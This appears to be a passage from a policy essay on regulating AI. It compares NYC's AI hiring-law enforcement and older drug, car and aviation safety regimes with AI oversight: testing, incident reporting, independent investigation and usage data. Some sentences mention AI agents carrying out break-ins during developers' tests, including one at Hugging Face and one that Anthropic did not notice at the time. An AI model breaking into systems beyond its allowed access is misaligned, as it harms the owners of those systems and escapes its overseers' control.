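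In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of state auditors' test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer. The department had checked the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but state auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same group. These companies had all published audits, so the check left out the employers most likely to be ignoring the law.

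According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, but declined to investigate why so few people complain or to set up a way to find violations without a complaint. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt say the law does allow proactive enforcement.

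Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a data analysis division. Illinois has taken a more direct approach. An employer's use of AI that has a discriminatory effect has been a civil rights violation there since January 2026, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

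A better statute could fix many of the weaknesses in New York's law, because most of them have little to do with how hard AI is to understand. The council could make every employer declare its hiring software, collect the audits in a public register and set a limit on bias. It would still have to choose a good measure of bias.

### Which supports AI has

The older laws relied on several kinds of support, some of which now exist for AI in a weaker form.

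| Support | Medicines, cars and aircraft | AI in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that predict results in use | Controlled trials, crash tests, measured failure rates | Sampling for narrow products; no equivalent for general-purpose models |
| Power to stop a product | Refusing a drug, recalling a car, grounding an aircraft | The EU can restrict access to its market; Congress has passed no comparable law |
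| Reports of failures | Duties on drug companies; protected reports from pilots | California requires reports of critical incidents; New York will from January 2027 |
| Independent investigation | A permanent public board for air crashes | Outside researchers whom the developer lets in |
| Records of use | Miles driven, flights, patients in trials | Mostly companies' private records |

The last kind of support, public data, is easy to overlook. Researchers can debate the effect of the 1966 car law because governments counted both traffic deaths and miles driven. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many hours their agents run, so the public cannot tell whether a rise in break-ins means agents have become more dangerous or people are using more of them.

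Congress could require those figures without waiting for better science. It could also create a permanent investigator. METR's staff could examine the Hugging Face break-in only because OpenAI let them, whereas an air-crash investigator does not need the airline's permission and can spend a year or more on an investigation.

Protected reporting might also have helped in 2026. A prompt report of the first break-in during Irregular's tests could have led the other developers to check their own tests, just as a warning from United might have saved the TWA passengers. But somebody would have had to notice the break-in first, and Anthropic did not notice its own at the time.

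### Where the comparison breaks down

A drug can stay the same for decades, so evidence from an old trial remains useful. Even a modest change to a familiar product can be dangerous, as Boeing showed when it added MCAS to an aircraft first certified in 1967. AI developers change their products much more often. If the FDA's ten-month goal had applied to GPT-6 Astra from its release in September 2026, the review would have ended in July 2027, but its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, existed by December 2026.

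Older products also have a narrower purpose than general-purpose AI models. The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, and although doctors can prescribe it for others, it remains a treatment for patients. Hiring software is also narrower, so the older laws are a better guide to regulating it than to regulating frontier models.

The most serious difference is that people and institutions could still write better rules after the deaths that led to the older laws, but would not be able to after the irreversible AI catastrophe that Bengio and colleagues fear.

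Legislators sometimes act on a disaster that mostly happened in other countries. Congress passed the 1962 drug law within three months of the first big newspaper story about Kelsey and thalidomide. It could move that fast partly because Senator Estes Kefauver had already held years of hearings on drug prices and the poor evidence that drugs worked.
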